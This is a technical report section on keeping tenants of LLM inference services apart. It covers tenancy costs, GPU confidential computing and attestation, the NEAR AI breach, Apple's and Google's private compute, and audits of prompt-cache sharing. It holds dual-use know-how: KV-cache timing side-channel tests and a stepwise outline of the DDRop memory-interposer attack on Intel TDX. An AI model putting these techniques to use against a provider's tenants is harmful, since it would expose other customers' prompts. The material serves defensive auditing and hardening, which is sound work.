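Measured AI's *Neoclouds* puts the rental price of an H100 on one-year terms at about $2.65 per hour in May 2026. The table uses this price and the assumption that half a GPU costs half as much. The attacker is another customer of the same provider.

| Arrangement | What the attacker must break | What the tenant pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared engine | Only the engine's own separation; timing a shared cache requires no break-in | The tokens it uses |
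| Own engine in a container on a shared GPU | The attacker's own engine, then the container, the driver or the GPU's memory | Its own copy of the weights and a share of GPU time |
| Own engine in a MIG partition | The attacker's own engine, then the container, the driver or the partition | About $1.33 per hour for half an H100, busy or idle |
| Own GPU in a virtual machine | The hypervisor, or shared links for a side channel | About $2.65 per hour |
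| Own machine | The provider's network, its management systems or a network card that an earlier tenant altered | About $21 per hour for eight H100s |

A container on a shared GPU is a much weaker barrier against customers who can run their own code on the provider's GPUs than against customers who can only send prompts, who would first have to take over an engine. SemiAnalysis advises against using containers as the only separation between tenants, and considers virtual machines on shared hardware safer but still risky.

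MIG can also use a GPU more efficiently than time-sharing. *NVIDIA MIG Boosts AI Infrastructure ROI by 33% Over Time-Slicing* (Ellis, 2026) reports an NVIDIA benchmark in which an A100 handled 1.00 request per second with MIG and 0.76 with time-sharing. Both methods reserve memory for each tenant, so neither offers the savings of a shared engine.

Sharing a machine saves the most money when the model is big and each tenant sends few requests. Suppose a machine with eight H100s ran at the speeds Cloudflare measured for Kimi K2.6, which were 125 tokens per second for one request and 2,192 for 64. At $21.20 per hour, a million output tokens would cost about $47 for a tenant alone on the machine sending one request at a time, and $2.69 when 64 requests share it. A tenant large enough to keep 64 requests running would pay the lower price on its own machine too, so separate hardware is much easier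 to justify for large tenants than for small ones.

Giving each tenant a separate engine avoids the shared batches and block tables described in earlier sections, but only if the rest of the system is separate too. If two tenants' engines load cached blocks from the same external store, or use the same prefill servers, the tenants can again receive each other's data or detect each other's cached text. The operator needs salts and ownership checks in those shared parts, even if each tenant has its own decode machine.

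## Confidential computing on GPUs

A tenant with its own engine, or even its own machine, still has to trust the provider, because whoever controls the host can normally read the prompts in its memory. Confidential computing reduces this need for trust by running software in memory that the hardware is designed to keep the operator from reading. It can protect a shared engine from its host, but not the engine's tenants from each other.

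### How a request reaches a protected GPU

On the processor, the protected area is usually a confidential virtual machine. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how the parts work together on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. If tenant A sends a prompt to such a server, the process looks roughly like this:

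1. The server starts the confidential virtual machine, and the processor records a measurement, a kind of fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs a report that contains this measurement, and the GPU signs a report about its own state. The signatures lead back to keys from Intel and NVIDIA. This is attestation.
3. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the processor only after the reports pass the checks.
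4. A's software compares the reports with the software it is willing to trust and agrees on an encryption key with the server.
5. A encrypts the prompt with this key. The provider's network and host pass it on but can't read it.
6. The engine decrypts the prompt inside the virtual machine. The GPU driver encrypts the data again, puts it in a buffer outside the protected memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it.
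7. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted data. If the model is spread over several B200s, they encrypt the traffic between them. The answer returns to A the same way.

Sources disagree about whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that it is, but their measurements of encryption overhead don't cover GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of protecting model weights, describes the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as unencrypted. The GPU instead controls which programs may read it, because encrypting every access would be too slow. This account is more specific and seems more likely to be right. Either way, the host can't read the memory directly.

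Outsiders can check only part of this chain. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the GPU driver's kernel module was the only open-source component. Its description of how some of the others behave relies on inference or guesswork.

Step 4 also has a known weakness, because a report identifies the software on a machine but not where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie the report to the encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from showing A the report of a genuine server while A encrypted its data for a compromised one. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

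### Why tenants of one engine stay exposed to each other

When it works, this arrangement keeps prompts from the provider's administrators, the host's operating system and the hypervisor, but the host can still observe some of what the virtual machine does. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research in which a host traced which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine accessed. AMD considers such side channels known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. They could leak information about prompts, since an engine looks up pieces of the text in a table when it splits a prompt into tokens.

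In a shared engine, the prompts of tenants A and B are in the same virtual machine, and their KV caches are in the same pool of GPU memory. The hardware treats all of this as one program's data, so a faulty block table can still give B one of A's blocks. The Workers AI leak could have happened on protected servers too. Timing attacks on a shared cache should still work, because confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations, so a cache hit saves about as much time as it does without confidential mode.

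Attestation can also help tenants indirectly. If the measurement covers the engine's version and settings, tenant A can check that the server runs a version of SGLang with the fix for late writes, or that it adds a separate cache salt for each customer. On an ordinary service, A has to take the provider's word for this.

### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run in confidential virtual machines. On 8 November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in the SGLang inference engine to run code on one of its servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, says that the intruder could have observed the requests that server was processing, including those in confidential mode. Customers encrypt their prompts before sending them, but the engine has to decrypt a prompt to process it, and the intruder had control inside the protected environment.

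The intruder also used the server to reach other parts of the company's infrastructure. They downloaded account details of about 100 users and accessed 18 agents that ran on an older system without confidential computing. The agents' data included chat histories. Logs the intruder could read contained two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from its chat service.

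A customer who checked the attestation report during the breach would probably have got the same valid result as the day before. The server was running the software NEAR AI had published, which contained the flaw. A launch measurement records what the machine loaded at startup and doesn't change when an attacker's request makes that software do something new.

Attestation could still prove that the hardware was genuine and that the operator had not swapped in a different engine, but not that the engine was free of flaws or that nobody had taken it over. NEAR AI keeps the code, dependencies and configuration public, which lets outsiders look for such flaws, but this only helps if someone finds them before an attacker does.

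NEAR AI's report doesn't mention the prefix cache. An attacker who controls an engine can normally read its KV cache, so a server that keeps caches for hours would expose more in such a breach than one that deletes them after each answer.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known service of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. *Private Cloud Compute* requires each server to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. Apple's staff must not be able to see the data, even while the server is processing it.

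Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can examine it, and has promised to do this for every version it puts into production (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple devices check a server's attestation and refuse to send data to software that Apple hasn't approved.

The service also tries to hide who sent each request. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) describes this part of the design as anonymous authorization, which lets a server confirm that a device may use the service without learning whose device it is. In Apple's original design, requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the device's network address. An attacker who had taken over a few servers would therefore find it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to those servers.

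In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone:

- Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service.
- For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one forged signature should not be enough.
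- A separate process handles the first reading of each request's network data.
- Servers frequently restart the inference software that users share.
- A separate confidential virtual machine with no outside input holds the attested keys.

The last three measures would limit a breach like NEAR AI's. An intruder who took over the engine couldn't simply copy the keys and would lose control at the next restart. Until then, the intruder could probably read the requests passing through it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview period over the summer.

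Apple's announcement doesn't mention prompt caches. A strict reading of the rule against keeping personal data would forbid a server to save a user's KV cache between requests, but would let it keep a cache of Apple's own standard instructions. This restriction removes most of what a timing attack could find, but requires much more computation for long conversations. In the earlier example of a 100-turn agent session, the servers would process about 50 times as many prompt tokens as they would if they saved the cache.

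Hiding identities also makes it harder to give each user a separate cache. A server that doesn't know who sent a request can't derive a salt from the account. The device could send a random secret as the salt, but if it used the same one every time, the server could link that user's requests. Changing the salt for every conversation would be a reasonable compromise, since most of an agent's cache hits occur within one session.

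### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, on its own AI chips (TPUs). The company says only attested software runs on the protected machines and administrators can't access it. The machines also attest to each other and encrypt their traffic, which should protect any KV cache they exchange from someone watching the network. The software still has to control whether two users may share a cached prompt, because these measures don't.

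An outside security company examined the service and found three problems in its attestation that could allow denial of service and attacks on the protocol. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google was working on fixes. The security company concluded that users were well protected from malicious insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose their data. Apple's service on Google's hardware lowers this risk by giving Apple control of the software.

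### What protection costs for short and long prompts

Confidential mode can have little effect on throughput, but only with suitable software. Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1% to 3% for typical requests with careful configuration, and by 30% to 40% with standard software.

Much of the avoidable loss comes from the instructions the processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a test with vLLM, the processor sent about 185 instructions per step, which adds

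185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, almost exactly as predicted. Engines can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling many instructions into one. They also need a background worker to copy each new token back to the CPU so the GPU doesn't have to wait. Without one, SGLang lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a single GPU. A patched version running another model lost less than 1% in the basic test.

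When a model is spread over several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of this overhead occurs during prefill. The table shows results for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s with a tuned version of SGLang.

| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Requests at once | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 32 | 7.4% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 14.4% |
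| 1,024 | 2,048 | 32 | About 3% |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.9% |
| 32,768 | 2,048 | 16 | Too small to measure |

The performance loss from confidential computing can grow with prompt length. In another test with 256-token answers, the same model lost 9.0% at prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% at 32,000. This setup divided attention between GPUs, which had to exchange more encrypted data as the prompt grew. For a different model, which kept each request's attention on one GPU, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. None of these tests used prompts longer than about 32,000 tokens, so the loss for a million-token prompt is unknown.

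Results on the older H100 vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a performance loss of 4% to 8%, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses. Total output fell by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model, from 994 to 820. The average time to first token rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one. The larger model reached its maximum throughput with about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

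Differences in software probably explain much of the gap between these studies, though Wang and colleagues didn't trace where the time went. An operator should measure its own setup at full load before promising a response time.

### Moving a protected cache

Confidential computing adds much more overhead when the KV cache leaves the GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the host to the GPU at 51.6 GB per second without it and between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second with it. The 16 GiB cache of a full-length Llama-3.1-8B prompt would take about 0.3 seconds to transfer without it and 1.7 to 4.9 seconds with it. Extra processor threads don't help, because each GPU's connection uses only one core for encryption at a time.

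Small transfers are even slower, with 64 KB copies reaching only 1.9 GB per second, because each copy has a fixed setup time. This could be a problem for methods that keep most of a long conversation's cache in host memory and fetch selected entries, as vLLM does with GLM-5.3. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping the whole cache on the GPU, which is hard when many tenants send very long prompts.

In disaggregated serving, network cards normally copy a cache directly from one machine's GPU memory to another's, but confidential mode on these servers blocks this. The data has to travel from the first GPU to its machine's processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then to the second GPU. The study did not measure this route. As a rough guide, the 100-turn session described earlier moves about 1.3 TB of cache between machines, which would take around 130 seconds in total at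 10 GB per second, compared with 26 seconds over an unprotected 400-gigabit link.

A new standard called TDISP should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data inside the protected area, but the tested servers didn't yet support it.

### Attacks on protected memory

Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from a provider with physical access to the server, but several recent attacks have broken this protection. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM targets older DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes the first such attack on the DDR5 memory of current servers, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes a later one that changes what the memory stores. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's protection.

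| Attack | Public since | Access the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Host control and a low-cost DDR4 interposer | Redirects protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Host control and a DDR5 interposer costing under $1,000 | Steals attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Host control and one short visit to install a $159 interposer | Reads a victim's memory and forges attestation on Intel TDX |
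| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Reads and changes a victim's memory and forges attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |

The interposer attacks exploit compromises that chip makers accepted to encrypt large memories. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers covered up to 512 MB, while the server version covers up to 1 TB. On servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An attacker watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values, and TEE.fail uses these repeats to recover a secret signing key.

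With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for any machine. Without having to attack the GPU, they also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran an unprotected chatbot service that passed the checks.

DDRop exploits another gap. The processor can decrypt what it reads, but it can't tell whether the data is current. On Intel TDX, the attack works as follows:

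1. The attacker leaves prepared data in a part of memory that will later hold a protected page table.
2. Intel's trusted firmware tries to overwrite it with empty entries. The interposer causes an error and hides the warning, so the memory module discards the write.
3. The processor treats the old data as a valid page table. The attacker's own virtual machine can now reach any physical address.

As in the Workers AI leak, the system reads old data that new data should have replaced. With this access, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as plain text and then removed the traces. They could also give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's optional stronger protection mode blocks the first attack but not the second.

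Intel and AMD don't plan to stop physical attacks with interposers on current products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave that reason for the technique behind Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a software update can't change the memory encryption. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

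These attacks are a small concern for isolation between API customers, who can't install hardware in a data centre or control the host. They matter more to a tenant that chose the service to keep its prompts from the operator. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack because outsiders can't reach the machines. But an employee, a contractor or someone in the supply chain might be able to, and Mior doesn't require going to the data centre.

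The risk is greatest when a tenant doesn't know who runs the hardware, as in networks that accept any machine with a valid attestation. Some of these networks now also check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. With either check, the tenant must again place some trust in whoever guards the building, often the same provider it wanted to keep out.

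## Testing and operating an isolated service

An attestation report identifies the software that a server started with, but doesn't show whether that software keeps tenants apart. Someone has to test the running service to find out. A customer with two accounts can look for shared caches from outside. The provider can also inspect the engine's memory, replay recorded traffic and cause failures on purpose.

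### Auditing a service from outside

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. Their test needs two users, a simulated attacker and a simulated victim, and compares two kinds of response time:

1. For a miss, the attacker sends a new prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counts as one token.
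2. For a possible hit, the victim first sends a different random prompt between one and 25 times. The attacker then sends a prompt that begins with the same 4,750 letters.

The null hypothesis is that nothing the victim sends affects the attacker's response times, so both sets of times come from the same distribution. If the two users share a cache, the second set should tend to be faster. Gu and colleagues collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

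*D* = max over *t* of ( *F*hit(*t*) − *F*miss(*t*) )

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of responses that arrived within time *t*. With *n* samples of each kind, the probability of a gap of *D* or more by chance is roughly e^(−*nD*²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, so with 250 samples of each kind, their test can detect only gaps of about 0.27 or more.

An attacker who answers "cached" whenever a response arrives before a fixed time has an advantage equal to that gap, so a service could pass the audit and still give this attacker an advantage of 0.2. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 at the same threshold would take about 1,840 samples of each kind. Such a strict threshold makes sense for researchers about to publicly accuse a company. A provider testing its own service could accept a 1% risk of a false alarm and could then detect a gap of about 0.14 with 250 samples.

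The audit found caching at eight services. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as documented. A test with 25 victim requests per sample used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

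Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

A negative result is harder to interpret because timing may miss real cache hits. DeepSeek's reported token counts showed that the researchers' repeated prompts were hitting the cache, but the response times showed no difference. In late 2025, Fahey found that timing failed to detect hits on the tester's own cache on OpenAI, and that hits on Groq were slower on average than misses. An auditor should therefore first confirm that the method can detect an account's own hits, and use reported token counts where they exist.

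The KeyPooling audit of August 2026 included this check. Sun and colleagues also tested three unnamed services without a relay. Two kept the tested accounts or workspaces separate. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share a cache, with 832 more cached tokens than the usual background of 128. The experiment didn't vary the identifier, so it's uncertain whether the identifier affected the result.

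Rare cache sharing between customers takes many trials to detect. In Fahey's study, customers of one relay hit each other's OpenAI cache in 4.8% of tests. At that rate, five independent trials would miss the leak 78% of the time, and a 95% chance of detecting it takes 61 trials.

*KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), a blog post with test scripts, describes a simpler test that customers can run themselves with two accounts. One account repeatedly sends a long prompt. The other sends five candidate texts once each, including one that matches the prompt. In a trial on vLLM, the matching text took 76 milliseconds and the other four took 133 to 136.

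The candidate texts must have the same length, because a short text that misses the cache can be faster than a long one that hits it. Each text can be used only once. Even with separate caches, the right text would be fastest one time in five by chance, so a customer should repeat the test with new texts. The right text would be fastest three times in a row by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Two-world tests on recorded traffic

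A provider can run the two-world comparison on its own servers, with test accounts as victim and attacker. It could follow the example of Sun and Xiao, who loaded a server with requests that matched the arrival times and lengths in a public record of real traffic. They also repeated the main experiment with new random text and the same settings. A provider could use its own traffic records instead, which need to include only request times and lengths, not customers' prompts.

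A decision rule tuned to one set of results will look better on those results than on new ones. The tester should therefore choose the rule on half of the trials and score it on the rest. If there is no leak and the rule answers "cached" half the time, the 95% margin of error with *n* trials in each world is about

1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

With 60 trials in each world, the margin of error is 0.18, which is too wide to rule out a useful attack. Reducing it to 0.02 requires about 4,800 trials in each world.

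Sun and Xiao recommend measuring all of the attacker's later requests, not just the probe, and letting the attacker use several accounts. Results also depend on where the tester measures. The false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9% when the attacker's requests went through an encrypted proxy on another machine. Testing next to the engine is better for finding leaks, while testing through the public connection better shows what a customer could exploit.

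The test also has to use the model that customers will use. Some models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary instead of separate keys and values for each token. To save this summary when the cache is shared, vLLM may pause prefill at the point where another account's cached text ends. A request that reuses no cached text then takes 11 to 25 milliseconds longer, and its cached-token count does not show the delay.

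If every tenant has a separate salt, the two worlds should look the same. The test is still worth running after each software update, because a new cache store or backup route might drop the salt.

### Marked texts and prompts at the limit

A provider can use random strings, called marks, to detect a server that gives one tenant another's data, which timing tests won't find. Each mark belongs to one test tenant and must never appear in another's answer. On a test server, each simulated tenant puts its mark in a long prompt and asks the model to repeat it. The tester checks that every answer contains the right mark and no others. A missing mark can reveal that the engine lost the prompt and read other memory, even if that memory held nothing recognisable.

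Marks can also help on a live service. Sun and colleagues suggest that an operator put a unique text at the start of its own protected prompt and check whether it turns up in a cache that should never hold it. Searching customers' answers for marks would miss many leaks. Suppose marked prompts wrote 1% of the pages in memory, and each of 155 leaked responses, the number in the Workers AI incident, drew on one random page. The chance that at least one drew on a marked page is

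1 − 0.99¹⁵⁵ ≈ 79%

The chance of finding the leak is lower because the model may not repeat the mark.

Prompts near the limits need their own tests. For the Workers AI configuration, a tester could send one prompt just below the pool size of 681,280 tokens, one just above it, one that leaves only enough of the context window for a short answer, and one that exceeds the window. All four would cost about $5 at Cloudflare's list price. Other test tenants should be active at the same time so that old pages contain recognisable text.

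Each prompt should have marks at the beginning, middle and end, because a failed transfer may lose only part of the cache. The server must return all the marks or a clear error. Models can overlook details in long prompts even when the engine works correctly, so the tester should repeat a failed prompt on a server that doesn't transfer or reuse caches.

The tester can look for late writes by canceling many long requests during transfer and immediately giving their memory to another tenant. The test server could also fill freed pages with a fixed pattern. If a page still holds the pattern when a request is about to read it, the new data never arrived.

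### Operating rules

Rechecking memory against the context window after every configuration change prevents the server from accepting prompts it can't store. The operator has to check prefill and decode servers separately, because their capacities can differ. For example, Cloudflare stores Kimi K2.6's cache in 8 bits on decode servers but in 16 bits on prefill servers, so the same amount of memory holds half as many tokens on prefill servers. The safest approach is an automatic check that stops a server from starting if either the prefill or the decode cache is too small to hold a full window.

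When the software can't tell who owns some data, it should reject the request. This rule addresses wrong block tables, lost salts and backup routes that combine customers. Sun and colleagues tested it on five relay programs by making one customer's provider credential fail. That customer received errors, and none of the programs switched to the other customer's credential. But the rule makes a service less reliable. In a separate simulation with many deliberate failures, about a sixth of 50,000 request histories ended in a refusal.

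Deleting data sooner limits what an intruder can take from a server and gives an attacker less time to test guesses. Deletion has to cover every copy, including those in host memory, on disks and in shared stores. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its Containers product, a separate service for running customers' programs, could expose disk data left by earlier customers. Outside researchers had found that flaw too.

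Quick patching fixes known faults. Cornelißen notes that operators who can't yet upgrade from SGLang 0.5.19 or 0.5.20 can use temporary settings, but these don't replace the update. Operators also need to recognise security problems that users report as something else. For example, the public report of the SGLang bug behind the Workers AI leak mentioned only nonsense output. On a server with several tenants, operators should treat nonsense output as a possible data leak until someone finds the cause.

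The engine can also record which account wrote each block and raise an alarm when another account reuses it. With separate salts, such reuse should occur only for approved public templates. Many requests that begin alike but continue differently may come from someone guessing a prompt. This pattern is useful only as a warning, because an attacker can hide it by spreading the guesses over several accounts and days.

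After a leak, the provider has to inform both the customers who received data and those it belonged to. The owners are harder to find, but a log of which recent requests used each page would help, and it doesn't need to contain any text. Cloudflare published its explanation of the Workers AI leak almost seven weeks after the first alert. According to Cornelißen, the explanation doesn't mention whether the company informed the affected customers. Delaying technical details until a patch is available can be reasonable, but customers need to know much sooner that their data may have leaked.

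### One provider, three kinds of customer

Suppose a provider serves a hospital, a software company whose agents run 500,000-token sessions, and anonymous free users. The following choices would suit them.

| | Hospital | Software company | Free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy | Its own machine | Its own machines during working hours | Shared machines without paying customers |
| Cache scope | One patient's case | One software project | One chat session |
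| Retention after last use | 5 minutes, GPU memory only | 1 hour, GPU and host memory | 5 minutes, GPU memory only |
| Main tests | Marked records for two test patients; repeated prompts after 5 minutes | Marks in prompts of 500,000 tokens and at the limits; cancelled requests; search for old data at handover | Two-world tests between sessions; overload tests |
| Main remaining risk | Provider's staff, or a fault that mixes two patients' data | A fault that exposes a whole codebase | An intruder in the engine who reads everyone's current prompts |
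| Main cost | About $186,000 a year | About $4,700 a month per machine | Repeated processing of the common opening |

The hospital has the strongest reason to use separate hardware, because it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's record. A dedicated machine keeps other customers' requests out of the engine, but staff and patients still share that engine, so each patient's case needs its own salt. At the earlier price of about $21 an hour for eight H100s, the machine costs about $186,000 a year, whether busy or idle. Running a smaller model on one GPU would cost about $23,000 a year.

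Short retention adds little delay for the hospital, because a 20,000-token record takes about two seconds to process again at the 10,160 tokens per second that Cloudflare measured for GLM 5.2 prefill. Confidential computing would reduce the risk from the provider's staff, but it would also lower throughput by a few percent on a well-tuned server.

Sharing a machine saves the software company less than usual. Cloudflare's 4-bit GLM 5.2 leaves room for about 1.18 million tokens of cache on eight GPUs, and two of the company's sessions nearly fill that space. If the company can keep its own machines busy, they cost little more than shared ones. Renting a machine for ten hours a day on 22 working days would cost about $4,700 a month at the same hourly price, though a flexible contract would probably cost more.

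At night, the provider could use these machines for other paying customers. It would have to restart the engine and erase host memory and disks at each handover. It should not serve anonymous users on them, because one who took over the engine might leave altered software behind.

The company needs longer retention because its prompts take a long time to process. Rebuilding a 500,000-token cache would occupy a prefill machine for at least 49 seconds, so a five-minute limit would make developers wait after every short break. Whether keeping the cache for an hour is practical depends on how much memory the model uses per token. At 128 KiB per token, one idle session takes up 61 GiB, while at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the part of the cache that grows takes up less than half a gigabyte.

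Free users can share an engine, since separate machines would be far too expensive. The server creates a random salt for each session, so the service needs no names or accounts. If a million sessions a day begin with the same 2,000-token instructions, processing those instructions separately for each session takes about 55 machine-hours at the GLM 5.2 speed, or roughly $1,200 a day. Cloudflare's machines have more memory than H100s and would probably cost more, but a free service would probably use a smaller, cheaper model.

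A limit of perhaps 32,000 tokens per prompt would stop one free user from blocking the queue for long. It wouldn't stop someone who opens thousands of sessions, so the provider also needs limits by network address or device. After a leak, the provider can reach anonymous users only through a public notice or a message on the service.

### What customers can check

The hospital can use its own test patients to check whether salts separate their caches, and the software company can measure how well the model recalls marks in a 500,000-token prompt. Either can also resend a prompt after the promised retention period. A cache hit would prove that the provider had kept the data too long, but an unused copy could remain on a disk even if the prompt misses the cache.

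These results apply to one model and route at the time of the test. Sun and colleagues found that two routes through the same relay program could treat customers' identities differently. Customers therefore need to repeat their tests after changing models or providers, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed.

Customers cannot see the answers that other customers receive, so if a hospital's data appeared in one, the hospital would learn about it only from the recipient or the provider. The hospital also has to trust the provider to delete every copy, control staff access and count the affected requests correctly after an incident. A contract can set a deadline for notification and give the customer the right to an independent audit with access to the provider's logs. With confidential computing, the customer can also check which engine version and settings the server started with.
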